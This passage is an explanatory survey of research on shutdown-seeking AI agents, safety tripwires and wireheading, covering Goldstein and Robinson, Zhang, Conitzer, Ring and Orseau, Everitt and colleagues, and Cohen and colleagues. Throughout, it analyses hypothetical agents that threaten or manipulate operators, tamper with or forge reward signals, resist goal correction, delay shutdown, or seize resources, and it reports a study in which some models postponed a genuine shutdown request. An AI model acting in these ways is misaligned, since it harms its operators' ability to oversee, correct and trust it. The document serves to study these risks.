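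Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every kind of learner can have the property, and mention policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly according to the rewards that follow. Jena and colleagues and Burda and colleagues both trained their agents with a method of this kind. The approach also does not suit interruptions that the agent should prepare for. If the warehouse robot stops at two o'clock every morning, its owner would like it to put down its box first, but a robot that acts as though nobody will interrupt it has no reason to. The indifferent agent that left the stop code out of its machines had the same weakness.

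The method also assumes that the designer has written the correct reward for the task. Nobody has interrupted the robot beside the pit. It jumps because −6 is more than −10, and a safely interruptible learner would make the same choice.

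## Agents whose main goal is to be shut down

The robot beside the pit ends its own episode because its designer made the penalty for each step too large. Goldstein and Robinson propose creating such a preference on purpose, by giving an AI shutdown as its only terminal goal and making it work to be shut down. In the three-step model, this is like setting the shutdown reward so high that the task no longer matters. By Theorem 2, such an agent will try to provoke a shutdown request. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might, but argue that people could cope with the result.

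### A goal that people can withhold

Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI a goal that is easy to define, easy to reach and of no use to anybody, then arranging things so that the AI has to do something useful to reach it. They call this "beneficial goal misalignment". Designers usually look instead for a goal that matches what people want, but such goals are hard to write down and hard to reach. Russell, for example, has proposed an AI that tries to achieve people's goals while starting out unsure what they are.

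One proposed design combines the shutdown goal with an "unfriendly environment," meaning barriers that keep the AI from its off switch. Operators remove the barriers once the AI has done enough work. The AI should also be able to get past each barrier by using an ability that the designers consider dangerous. If they are worried about hacking, for instance, reaching the switch should require hacking. The AI then works until the operators remove the barriers, unless it learns to hack first, in which case it uses that skill to turn itself off.

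Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it ends up shut down and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is its chance of being shut down. If its operators switch it off after nine jobs in ten, doing a job has an expected utility of 0.9. If the agent has only a 2 per cent chance of getting past the barriers that stop it from shutting itself down, it does the job. If that chance rises to 99 per cent, it tries to shut itself down instead of working.

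Around the same time, Zhang (2023) proposed a similar design in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, posted on LessWrong. A Meeseeks, from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, exists to perform one task, finds existence painful, and vanishes when the task is done. Zhang's AI values its task for its own sake but values shutting down more. It can switch itself off if it solves a "tripwire problem", which has to be hard enough that the AI normally works on its task, but easy enough that the AI would solve it well before it could do anything drastic. Designers could set several problems to detect general ability, skill outside the AI's assigned field, or awareness of its own situation. Zhang would rather make the problems too easy than too hard, since people can restart an AI that stopped too soon.

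The blog post *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (Slime Mold Time Mold, 2026) revived the proposal and gave a rule for setting the barriers. Finishing the task should be easier for the AI than switching itself off, which should be easier than killing anybody. In the cartoon, Meeseeks given a task too hard for them decide that killing the man who summoned them would be easier.

### Three claimed benefits

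The first benefit Goldstein and Robinson claim is that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could define shutdown as the AI's use of computing power falling below some threshold, and train for it by putting a shutdown button in the training environment and giving a large reward for every press. The same goal would work for an AI that runs a business and one that writes software. They think it would be considerably harder to train an agent to have the exact balance of goals that utility indifference requires.

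Training might still produce the wrong goal. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI that values pressing the shutdown button and disables the button so that it can keep pressing it, and another that tries to shut down as many times as possible. A commenter on their 2023 draft doubted that the training would carry over to other environments at all. The commenter argued that a model trained on many different tasks would learn to press the button in the one environment where pressing is rewarded, and would quickly detect when it was in a different one.

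Designers often speed up training by also rewarding steps towards the goal. Here the agent could then fail as it does in the three-state model of Marklund and colleagues, where it never moves past an intermediate stage to its real goal. The risk is especially high with shutdown, because the agent reaches it once and then stops. Suppose shutting down is worth 10 and each step towards the button is worth 0.1. An agent that paces back and forth in front of the button collects 0.1 every second step. Pacing forever is worth about 5 with a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent presses the button, but about 50 with a factor of 0.999, so it never does.

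The second claimed benefit is avoiding what Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment. Suppose an AI's goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. It makes a million and is 99.999 per cent sure that it has succeeded. If it maximises expected utility, never completely rules out failure, and cares only about reaching the goal, it still gains by making more paperclips or counting them again. It could keep using resources until it was competing with people for them. An AI that has shut down can't do any of this. It also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because it would have to be running to believe anything.

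An AI that wants to be shut down might still do harm before it shuts down. Suppose it wants to be off permanently, and there is a 5 per cent chance that if it presses the button now, the button will fail or somebody will restart it. It could try to disempower humanity first to make permanent shutdown more certain. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be a bad bet, since people might stop the AI and keep it running. If the attempt had a 60 per cent chance of success and failure meant never shutting down, the AI would do better to press the button, which has a 95 per cent chance of working.

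They add, following a reviewer's suggestion, that people who notice such an attempt could let the AI shut down. This would be sensible in an emergency, but it removes the deterrent. A failed attempt would then leave the AI with the same 95 per cent chance it started with, so trying would be worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98. Even if people always blocked the AI, the deterrent would work only if the AI put its chance of success below 95 per cent.

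The third benefit, and perhaps the biggest according to Goldstein and Robinson, is that the shutdown goal works as a tripwire. If the AI escapes its operators' control, it turns itself off, which alerts them. Ordinary monitoring has to catch an AI that may be hiding its abilities, but this AI has a reason to reveal them, because it can use them to shut itself down.

The barriers may give the AI a reason to acquire the abilities that people fear. Goldstein and Robinson reply that these abilities are useful for almost any goal, so other AIs would have reason to acquire them too, and that this AI would use them only to shut down. The first half of that reply seems too quick. Hacking may be of some use to an AI that makes paperclips, but the designers have made it the direct route to everything this AI values. Goldstein and Robinson's draft included a possible remedy that is missing from the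 published paper, which was to make the goal "either do not develop the ability, or shut down". An AI with this goal succeeds if it never learns to hack. They acknowledged in the draft that writing a reward function with this structure would be a challenge.

The tripwire doesn't catch two other failures. An AI that has secretly ended up with a different goal might behave like a shutdown-seeking one until its makers release it, and an AI that started with the right goal might lose it. Goldstein and Robinson concede that their approach does little about either. Slime Mold Time Mold suggests checking the goal by giving the AI a chance to turn itself off and seeing whether it does. But an AI with a different goal could also pass this test if it expected somebody to turn it back on.

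### Unsafe or useless

Soares and colleagues rejected agents that prefer shutdown because such agents have a reason to manipulate people into shutting them down. Goldstein and Robinson restate the objection as a dilemma. The AI is unsafe if its manipulation harms people, and if the manipulation merely succeeds, the AI is useless because people keep switching it off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) similarly describes an agent that shuts itself down at the first opportunity as fairly safe but not very useful.

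In a draft of their paper, Goldstein and Robinson dismissed the first half of the dilemma. They argued that a successful manipulation would do no significant harm because the AI would only shut down. This overlooks whatever the AI does to bring about the shutdown. In the published paper, they drop the claim and acknowledge that a manipulative AI might behave in the most annoying or dangerous ways it could find.

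In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson reply that manipulation is a fault in the environment, which designers can correct. Each failure ends with the AI switched off, so the designers can study what went wrong and build a better version. In their example, an AI draws disturbing pictures instead of cute animals. It would do this if disturbing pictures led to shutdown 95 per cent of the time and good work 90 per cent of the time. The designers could have the next version's operators tolerate bad pictures for longer, so that they led to shutdown only half the time, and that version would do the work. Goldstein and Robinson say that a decisive objection would have to show that no environment could work, which they doubt anybody can do. They are less sure about superintelligent agents.

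A slow shutdown, which leaves a misbehaving AI almost off for a while before turning it off completely, works on an agent that prefers to be shut down sooner. Suppose shutdown loses 1 per cent of its value for each day of delay. Being shut down after honestly completing a 20-day job is then worth about 0.82, while provoking the operators into switching the AI off in 2 days is worth 0.98. If the operators first keep a misbehaving AI almost off for an extra 30 days, provocation is worth only about 0.73, so the AI does the job. Any extra delay of more than 18 days would be enough for this job, but a year-long job would need an extra delay of almost a year.

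Goldstein and Robinson also consider giving up on making shutdown-seeking agents useful. They call the lost usefulness a "safety tax", meaning the benefits that people forgo to make an AI safe. This tax might tempt some firms to skip the safety measure. Thorstad uses this idea to argue that researchers should find out how far AIs resist shutdown before deciding which safety taxes are worth accepting. Goldstein and Robinson suggest avoiding the tax by using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development. Engineers would test their methods on these AIs, whose failures should be harmless, and then use the same methods to build AIs with ordinary goals.

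Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the deployed AIs would then have no tripwire. The tests would also leave out the final and riskiest step, in which the engineers replace the goal of shutting down with another. The tests could show that the engineers' methods reliably produce an AI that shuts down, but if those methods fail at the final step, the result may be an AI that doesn't stop. The tests might still reveal a good deal about how capable the new systems are.

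### A threat that costs the agent nothing

The replies so far assume that the operators can choose how to respond to misbehaviour. A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft argued that a shutdown-seeking AI could force them to shut it down by threatening serious harm. Other AIs might also make threats, but being shut down in response would stop them from pursuing their goals.

The commenter compared the shutdown-seeking agent with an AI that wants to make staples and threatens people to get money for a factory. Suppose the staple-maker expects 10 units of utility if it carries on as it is, 15 if it gets the money and 0 if its operators shut it down. The shutdown-seeking agent again gets 1 for being shut down and expects 0.9 from honest work.

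| How the operators respond to a threat | Agent that wants staples | Agent that wants shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| They give in | 15 | 1 |
| They switch it off to end the threat | 0 | 1 |
| They ignore it and put the agent back to work | 10 | 0.9 |

If the operators respond to every threat by either giving in or switching the AI off, the staple-maker gains from a threat only when they give in more than two-thirds of the time. The shutdown-seeking agent gains in both cases, because giving in to it means switching it off. If the operators do neither, it is no worse off than before the threat.

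The commenter pointed out that people who pay the staple-maker have to trust it not to take the money and make another threat, whereas switching off the shutdown-seeking agent stops it directly. This gives people a better reason to comply, so the shutdown-seeking agent's threat is more likely to work. The commenter also saw no reason for such an agent to stop at threats. Carrying out part of the threat would make shutdown more likely, as long as the agent could do still more harm if it stayed on.

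Another commenter replied that people should commit to shutting the AI down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. They would lose its work, but nobody would get hurt, and its designers would have to improve the next version. This would probably keep people safe from an agent that could make credible threats. But a threat would then be worth 1 to the agent and honest work 0.9, so it would make a threat immediately and never do any work.

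Operators who want useful work have to ignore some misbehaviour, as they did with the disturbing pictures. As with a fixed shutdown reward, they can do this only when the harm is small. If ignoring small harms lowers the chance of shutdown to 50 per cent after a small harm but leaves it at 99 per cent after a large one, the agent has a reason to choose the large harm. It works honestly only if honest work makes shutdown at least as likely as its most harmful option does.

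Designers could try to meet this condition by making shutdown almost certain after good work. That might be possible for short, easy jobs, and the commenter who raised the objection agreed that small tasks might not be a major problem. But an ambitious project may fail however hard the agent tries, and causing a disaster may be much easier than completing the project. Slime Mold Time Mold's rule that the task should be the easiest option therefore fails for the work people would most want from a very capable AI.

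A better defence is to give the agent an easier way to shut itself down. If an AI is skilled enough to threaten people effectively, the designers should already have made sure that it can use the same skill to reach the switch. Conitzer argues that if an AI can't get past its barriers but can manipulate the people it talks to, the barriers are too strong and the designers should weaken them. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of reaching the switch by itself has nothing to gain from a threat with a 98 per cent chance of success.

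This answers the objection as long as every ability an AI could use to do serious harm also lets it reach the switch. Designers would have to think of all those abilities in advance, and doing damage can take less skill than solving a puzzle meant to detect dangerous skill. For example, an AI with access to important equipment might do serious harm just by misusing it.

### Staying off, copies and successors

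Some people would object to building such an AI even if it never threatened anybody. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* lists as a potential problem that an AI with conscious experience might suffer from wanting not to exist. One commenter there thought this was a strong moral reason against the whole strategy. In reply, Zhang suspected that most of the intuition came from comparing the AI with suicidal people, and that the AI's wish might be no worse for it than any other unfulfilled goal.

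For designers who feel squeamish about this, Slime Mold Time Mold suggests an AI that loses points for every second it is active and can put itself to sleep. This is the reward of −1 per step from the pit example, but with a safer exit. Slime Mold Time Mold considers this design less safe than an AI that wants to stop permanently, because an AI that wants to sleep has a reason to get rid of anyone who might wake it. Goldstein and Robinson similarly distinguish temporary from permanent shutdown, because an AI that wants only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off.

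Several commenters on Goldstein and Robinson's draft thought that an AI seeking permanent shutdown would have the same problem, since it would want to make sure that nobody ever restarted it. Whether it would depends on how its goal is defined. If the AI values remaining off, it has a reason to care about everything that might happen after it shuts down. If it values only the act of shutting down, it has no reason to prevent a restart, but it might arrange one so that it could shut down again. If only the first shutdown counts, it might do anything once it was back on. Ideally, the AI would want to shut down as soon as possible whenever it was running and would be indifferent to the rest of time. A commenter on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* thought that only an AI this extremely short-sighted would be safe.

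If an AI can be copied, it is unclear what counts as shutting it down. Slime Mold Time Mold argues that a shutdown-seeking AI wouldn't want to copy itself, and that any copies would want to shut down too. That may be true of exact copies. Goldstein and Robinson worry more about how the AI thinks of its own identity. If it believed that splitting in two was a kind of death, it might make copies in order to die. They call it particularly dangerous for the AI to believe that it is identical with all its copies and all similar systems, because it might then try to destroy the whole world to make sure they were all off.

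The commenter Gwern argued that the question of what counts as the AI "itself" may have no good answer for language models. Such a model's calculation ends each time it predicts a piece of text. A surrounding program runs the model repeatedly to make it act like an agent, and other copies may be running on other machines. Engineers also compress, retrain and merge models. If only an exact match counts as "itself", an AI can shut down completely while a slightly altered version keeps running. A looser definition would have to cover every version that might be dangerous, and Gwern thought that anyone able to teach an AI that definition would already have solved harder problems than shutdown.

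In reply, one of the two philosophers pointed to agents that use a language model but keep their memories and plans as written text. Such an agent could count as shut down when it stops adding to its memory. Gwern objected that it could still act without recording anything, for instance by starting another program. This objection weakens the claim that shutdown is easy to specify. A seemingly precise threshold for computing power is useful only if the designer can say which computers to measure.

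The AI might also build a successor with a different goal. Suppose its operators promise to shut it down once it has made enough paperclips, and it builds specialised AIs to help. Goldstein and Robinson think it would probably build safe ones. Like its own makers, it would have to worry that an AI with the wrong goal could behave unpredictably, and in this case get in the way of its shutdown. Giving the helper a shutdown goal as well is a general-purpose way to avoid that.

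An AI that wants to be shut down needs its helpers to behave only until it is off, so it has much less reason than a human designer to worry about what they will do in the years ahead. A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft described an AI that earns its shutdown by building a research assistant. The AI restrains the assistant but never gives it a safe goal. People inspect the assistant, approve of it and let the first AI shut down, and the assistant then starts trying to escape. Gwern added that if an AI produces many variants of itself, those that don't seek shutdown are the ones still running later.

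Goldstein and Robinson accept that a shutdown-seeking AI might also resist attempts to remove its goal, since without the goal it would be less likely to shut down. It would therefore not be corrigible. They see this as a strength of the approach, which is meant to be safe without corrigibility. But if operators found they had trained a slightly wrong version of the goal, they would have to switch the AI off and start again, because they couldn't count on it to cooperate with a correction.

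### Shutdown first, the task second

Conitzer's July 2026 paper uses the shutdown goal as a safety valve. In one version, the AI's first goal is to shut down, and its second, if it fails at the first, is to do some useful task. This design resembles Zhang's and doesn't require the AI to trust a promise that people will switch it off after the work. The AI should usually be unable to reach its switch, so it should do the task.

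Conitzer compares this with designs in which an AI lets people shut it down if they want to. Those designs work well only if people can tell when an AI has become dangerous and are then willing to give up its services. A safety valve is supposed to shut the AI down without anyone having to make that decision.

An AI that ranks shutdown first might waste its time looking for a way to be shut down. If the ranking were strict, the smallest increase in its chance of shutting down would outweigh any amount of work, and it would never start its task. Conitzer thinks designers should be able to arrange things so that the AI soon does better by giving up on shutdown and doing its work.

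Suppose shutdown is worth as much to the AI as 1,000 hours of work. Another hour of searching is then worthwhile as long as it has more than a 0.1 per cent chance of success. The AI initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it can solve the puzzle guarding the switch and, if it can, a 90 per cent chance that it will do so in any given hour. If it keeps failing, its estimated chance of success falls from 45 per cent in the first hour to about 8 per cent in the second, 0.9 per cent in the third and 0.09 per cent in the fourth, so it stops after three hours and turns to its task. If the 90 per cent chance were only 1 per cent, the AI would search for about 219 hours before giving up.

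A puzzle that takes an AI a long time to solve can also do harm much later. Conitzer imagines a powerful AI that fails to reach its shutdown switch for a long time, while people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. If it then solves the puzzle and shuts down, people might be able to go back to an older, weaker version. But if the AI succeeded because something in the world had changed, such as the publication of a discovery, the older version might be able to shut down too. He therefore recommends puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

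Even an AI that can already reach the switch might delay shutdown to prepare in case something goes wrong, and change the world a great deal in the process. Suppose shutting down today has a 95 per cent chance of success, and a month of preparation would raise this to 99 per cent. A patient AI prepares for a month. If shutdown loses 1 per cent of its remaining value each day, waiting is worth only about 0.73, compared with 0.95 for acting now, so the AI shuts down today. Conitzer suggests asking the AI to shut down quickly, which has this effect.

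But the impatience that the designer adds to prevent delay also makes the AI less willing to work for its shutdown and makes provoking its operators more attractive. In the version where people promise to switch it off after a job, a 60-day job would be worth about 0.55 to this AI, while provoking its operators into switching it off within 5 days would be worth 0.95.

Training might also cause delay. Conitzer gives the example of an AI that has learned always to complete every objective it receives. If it is told to shut down first and do the task only if that fails, it might put off the shutdown until it has done the task as well as possible. Language models already show a milder form of this behavior. In *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), some models had unfinished work and so put off a shutdown request that they had verified as genuine.

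Conitzer also wants the AI to shut down gracefully, with as little effect on the world as possible. It shouldn't destroy the building that houses its computer, or start up other powerful AIs to check that it is really off. Describing a graceful shutdown precisely is as hard as describing most other goals, so he would also design the AI's surroundings to make the harmless way to shut down the quickest.

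His strangest example concerns an AI that reasons about other AIs. Suppose many similar AIs are all trying to shut down, and each has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding if it acts alone. If they all helped one another, each would have an 80 per cent chance, minus 5 percentage points for the time it spent helping. Under causal decision theory, an AI considers only what its act causes. Helping doesn't cause the others to help in return and lowers the AI's own chance by 5 points, so it doesn't help. Under evidential decision theory, the AI may help, because if it does, similar AIs probably do too. Its chance of shutting down is then 75 per cent if it helps and 50 per cent if it doesn't. The AI may also help under functional decision theory, where it considers what would happen if every agent that reasons in the same way made the same choice.

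An AI that cares only about its own shutdown could have a reason to shut down other AIs. Conitzer thinks that making the goal "to shut yourself down without help from other AIs" might be enough to prevent this. He admits that the example may seem fanciful and doesn't expect present systems to behave this way. But the safety valve is meant for AIs that can think at least as broadly as people, and people are most likely to underestimate the reasoning of such AIs.

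A commenter on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* argued that the AI might refuse to work. People build a shutdown-seeking AI because they expect it to work in return for being switched off. They wouldn't build one that never accepted this bargain, and the AI would rather not exist. So it may refuse, much as someone might refuse to pay ransoms so that kidnappers have no reason to target them. Zhang replied that the AI would value the task for its own sake, and might even value having been created. The commenter objected that the designers would then have to instil several exact desires in the right order, and that anyone who could do that could give the AI a safe and useful goal directly. Zhang still thought that a desire to stop at once would be unusually easy to instil, but wasn't certain.

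### Four assumptions

Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for the safety valve to work. He describes an AI by a list of scores, one for each of its abilities, and calls one list lower than another if every score in it is lower. For every list c that would make an AI dangerous, he assumes that there is a lower list a for which the following four statements hold:

1. Any AI whose scores are at least as high as those in a can reach its off switch.
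2. Before anyone builds an AI with the scores in c, they build and finish testing one whose scores, b, lie between a and c.
3. The AI with the scores in b goes straight to the switch and shuts itself down.
4. People then stop building stronger AIs.

It follows that nobody ever builds a dangerous AI. If somebody had built one with the scores in c, they would already have tested one with the scores in b. That AI would have been able to reach its switch and would have used it, and people would have stopped there. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and Conitzer offers it mainly to show how strong those assumptions are.

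Suppose an AI becomes dangerous when it scores 8 for persuasion and 6 for hacking, and can reach its off switch when it scores 5 and 4. The first assumption requires the designers to have found such a warning level for every dangerous combination of abilities, including those nobody has thought of. The second fails if a company moves from an AI that scores 4 and 3 to one that scores 9 and 7, because no AI in between gives a warning. The third fails if the AI delays, has learned a different goal, or decides to help other AIs first.

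The fourth assumption concerns how owners respond when their AI shuts itself down. They have lost a working product and have a strong incentive to turn it back on behind a slightly stronger barrier. Conitzer accepts that restarting it might be reasonable after a careful study of what happened. But if the owners strengthen the barrier every time the AI gets through, eventually only a dangerous AI will be able to pass it. People therefore still have to decide not to build a successor, even though the safety valve spares them the decision to switch off a useful machine.

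## Wireheading and the difference between a signal and an event

In the cases so far, an agent could collect the shutdown reward only if it actually received a request or shut down. But a reinforcement learner receives its reward as a number computed by sensors and software. A capable learner might find a way to produce that number without the request or the shutdown, which researchers call wireheading.

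The idea of wireheading goes back to experiments in the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in the reward centres of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a button. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the rats soon became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep. The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the term in a 1969 novella.

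An artificial agent wireheads when it controls its reward signal directly instead of doing what its designer meant the signal to measure. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learners, includes a small grid world where one square lets an agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10^16, the largest whole number the program can safely handle. No other reward in the grid comes close, so an agent that maximises reward goes to that square.

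*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes wireheading as a gap between the inner reward, which the agent would receive if it left the reward channel alone, and the observed reward, which it actually receives. A reward maximiser acts on the observed reward. If its work earns 3 but it has fixed the channel at 100, its inner reward is 3 and its observed reward is 100.

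### Three ways to collect a shutdown reward

Suppose the coffee robot has a microphone and a reward program. The program adds 12 to the robot's reward when the microphone picks up the owner's voice asking for a shutdown and the robot then complies. The robot doesn't have to wait for its owner to ask:

- It can engineer the request, for example by setting fire to the curtains so that its owner tells it to shut down.
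- It can forge the request by playing a recording of its owner's voice.
- It can alter the record by changing the program, or the number the program stores.

| What happens | Owner asks | Microphone picks up a request | Program runs as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner asks unprompted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot starts a fire | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot plays a recording | No | Yes | Yes |
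| The robot changes the program | No | No | No |

Forging the request and altering the record are wireheading in the strict sense, because they disconnect the reward from the event it stands for. The fire does not, because the owner really does ask and the robot complies. The program correctly adds 12, and the robot has satisfied the objective exactly as its designer wrote it.

The remedies therefore differ. A designer can make forgery harder by adding a second microphone or requiring a physical key, and can protect the record by encrypting the program or moving it to a computer the robot can't reach. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation and encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. But even perfect security wouldn't prevent the fire, because the equipment is already working properly. The designer has to change how much a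 request is worth compared with the work, as state penalties and utility indifference are meant to do.

Stopping only the wireheading can make things worse. When the task was worth 10 and the shutdown reward was 12, honest work was worth 10.2 and engineering a real shutdown request was worth 11.7. If a recording is certain to work, forging the request is worth 12, so the robot plays the recording and switches itself off. Its owner gets no coffee, but the house is undamaged. If the designer then installs a microphone that no recording can fool, the robot's best option is to engineer a real request.

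Some acts are harder to classify, such as a robot pressing its own shutdown button. If its utility function refers to the button's position, the press causes the real event. If the function refers to what the owner wants, the press only fakes a signal from the owner. An expected utility maximiser with the second function would gain nothing from the press, because it would know that its owner hadn't asked for shutdown. An agent would gain from faking the signal only if it cared about the signal itself.

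### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would choose to deceive their own senses. They imagined a "delusion box" through which everything an agent observes of the world passes. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The box changes nothing at first, but the agent can reprogram it to show whatever the agent chooses, and nothing in the outside world can detect this.

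They compared four agents, all based on AIXI and differing only in what they value and how they weight the future:

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward that comes with each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself those observations |
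| Prediction-seeking | Guessing its next observation correctly | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out false theories of its environment | Leaves it alone most of the time |

The agents have to learn that the box exists, so Ring and Orseau worked out how sure of this the reinforcement learner must be before it uses the box. Let P be the probability that there is a box, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if there is one and it doesn't use it. The maximum reward is 1, so using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. When r is 1/2, this threshold is 2/3.

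The goal-seeking agent can need much less convincing that the box exists. Its goal loses half its value with each step of delay. Suppose it could reach the goal honestly in five steps, or see a fake version of success in two. Finishing three steps sooner makes the goal worth eight times as much, so a one-in-eight chance that the box exists is enough. If a designer defines a shutdown goal by what the agent observes, such as a status light that reads "off", the agent could likewise satisfy it by faking the light.

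The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that their arguments aren't complete proofs, and that the knowledge-seeking agent has a very specialised utility function, whereas designers want to give agents many different tasks. A knowledge-seeking agent also wouldn't solve the shutdown problem. It needs its code intact to keep learning, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing it.

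In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a delusion box could still be harmful if the environment can rewrite its code. In their simple case, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that sets the box to show a reward of zero. An agent already receiving the maximum reward can't gain any more, but it would lose all of it if its code changed. They argue that the best possible reinforcement learner would then behave exactly like an agent whose only aim was to survive. It could still see danger coming, because it needs to fake only the reward and can leave its other observations unchanged.

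A reward meant to make shutdown attractive could therefore give a learner a reason to prevent it. A learner that shuts down gets 12 once. If it can alter the record, it can give itself 12 at every step for as long as it stays on, which adds up to 1,200 after 100 steps.

### Scoring the future by present standards

Everitt and colleagues look for designs in which the agent has no reason to interfere with its reward signal, rather than using security measures to keep the agent away from it. One such design goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that defines their rewards.

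An ordinary learner values a plan by adding up R(s_t; θ_t), the reward for the state of the world at each future time t under the reward function in place at that time. A learner with Schmidhuber's design adds up R(s_t; θ_now), applying its present reward function to every future state. Suppose the coffee robot could install a new program that gives it 1,000 per step for standing still. An ordinary learner would value ten steps of this at 10,000. A robot with Schmidhuber's design would value them at zero under its present program, because they include neither coffee nor a request, so it has no reason to install the new program.

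Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing diamonds and rocks. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but they mistakenly set the initial reward to +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user standing on the grid corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two squares that flip the values between +1 and −1. An ordinary learner makes both values +1 and collects everything.

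An agent with the repair behaves differently depending on whether it plans for changes in its own reward function. If it does, it foresees that it will stop collecting rocks after the correction, which counts as a loss under its present function. It leaves the two squares alone but walks around the user and keeps collecting rocks. This is Omohundro's argument that agents will protect their goals. If the agent instead plans as if its present reward function will never change, it neither avoids the user nor touches the squares, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues took this second version from the work on safely interruptible agents. For a designer who wants an agent that people can correct, the choice between the two versions matters as much as the repair itself.

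The repair deals with altering the record but not with forging the request. If the present reward program relies on the microphone, it gives 12 for an imagined future in which the robot plays a recording of the request. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite navigation receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. One solution, which they credit to Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that has just played a recording knows that its owner didn't speak. This works only if the reward program can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may seek out beliefs that the program misinterprets.

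Suppose both repairs work perfectly, and the coffee robot considers setting fire to the curtains. It correctly predicts that its owner will respond by asking it to shut down, and its current utility function assigns 12 to complying with a real request. Causing the request is therefore still worth more than doing its job. The robot hasn't changed how it scores outcomes or falsified any sensor readings, so neither repair applies. Everitt and colleagues exclude this kind of problem from their analysis and say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function.

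The designer could leave the 12 out of the robot's present function and switch the robot to a new function when a shutdown request arrives. Before the request, the robot would score every future by its task alone. If it plans as though its function will never change, it has no reason to cause or prevent a request. But like a safely interruptible robot, it does nothing to prepare for a shutdown. If it plans for the change, it has a reason to prevent the request.

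### Pressing the button or being off

An agent whose goal is its own shutdown raises the same difficulty, because a button press is only a signal that normally leads to a shutdown. Conitzer asks whether the agent should value the button press or the shutdown.

If the agent values the button press, it might cut the wire behind the button and keep pressing, like Goldstein and Robinson's agent that disables its button. It might also gather resources to make sure the first press really happened. If the agent values being off, a disconnected button doesn't help it, but any other way of being off would satisfy it, including Conitzer's extreme example of blowing up the world.

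His solution is to combine them, so that the goal is to press the button and thereby shut down.

| What happens | Values the press | Values being off | Values both, as cause and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent presses a working button | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The agent cuts the wire and presses the button | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| The agent destroys its own power supply | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
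| Its operators cut the power | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| The agent connects the button to explosives and presses it | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The combined goal rules out both failures Conitzer describes, but the last two rows of the table show new ones. If the goal is taken literally, the agent gets no credit when its operators cut the power before it reaches the button, so it has a reason to stop them. The goal also doesn't restrict what the agent does on its way to the button or how the press causes the shutdown, so an agent that finds the normal switch unreliable might prefer to use explosives.

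Conitzer's plan would limit this by making the harmless way of shutting down the quickest. The button should be extremely simple, fast and reliable, so the agent has little reason to improve on it. It should sit behind a fairly weak inner barrier and inside a much stronger outer one, and the designers would tell the agent that breaking through the outer barrier is not the preferred way to shut down. He also suggests a public web page that releases the agent from the inner barrier as soon as anybody visits it, so an agent able to manipulate people would only need to get one person to open the page.

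Training an agent to have the combined goal is also a problem. As long as the button works, an agent that values the press and an agent that values being off behave the same way and receive the same reward. The designer would have to train with broken buttons and other ways of switching off, and even then the agent might learn a different rule that fits those examples instead of the intended one.

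### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that giving the agent more evidence can't remove this ambiguity. They consider an idealised agent that must learn its goal from what it observes. People send it a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, but don't tell it what that was. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied them, and nothing it observes can refute this.

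The coffee robot, for example, has received a reward of 1 after every cup it delivered. It might conclude that the goal is to deliver coffee or that the goal is to receive a 1, since both theories fit its whole history. If it tampers with the program and receives a 1 without delivering any coffee, the result still fits the second theory. An agent that takes that theory seriously has a reason to intervene in how it gets its reward.

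Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, had already argued that reinforcement learning gives agents an incentive to gain power for this purpose. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the 2022 paper concludes that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. Such an agent is a more dangerous version of Ring and Orseau's survival agent.

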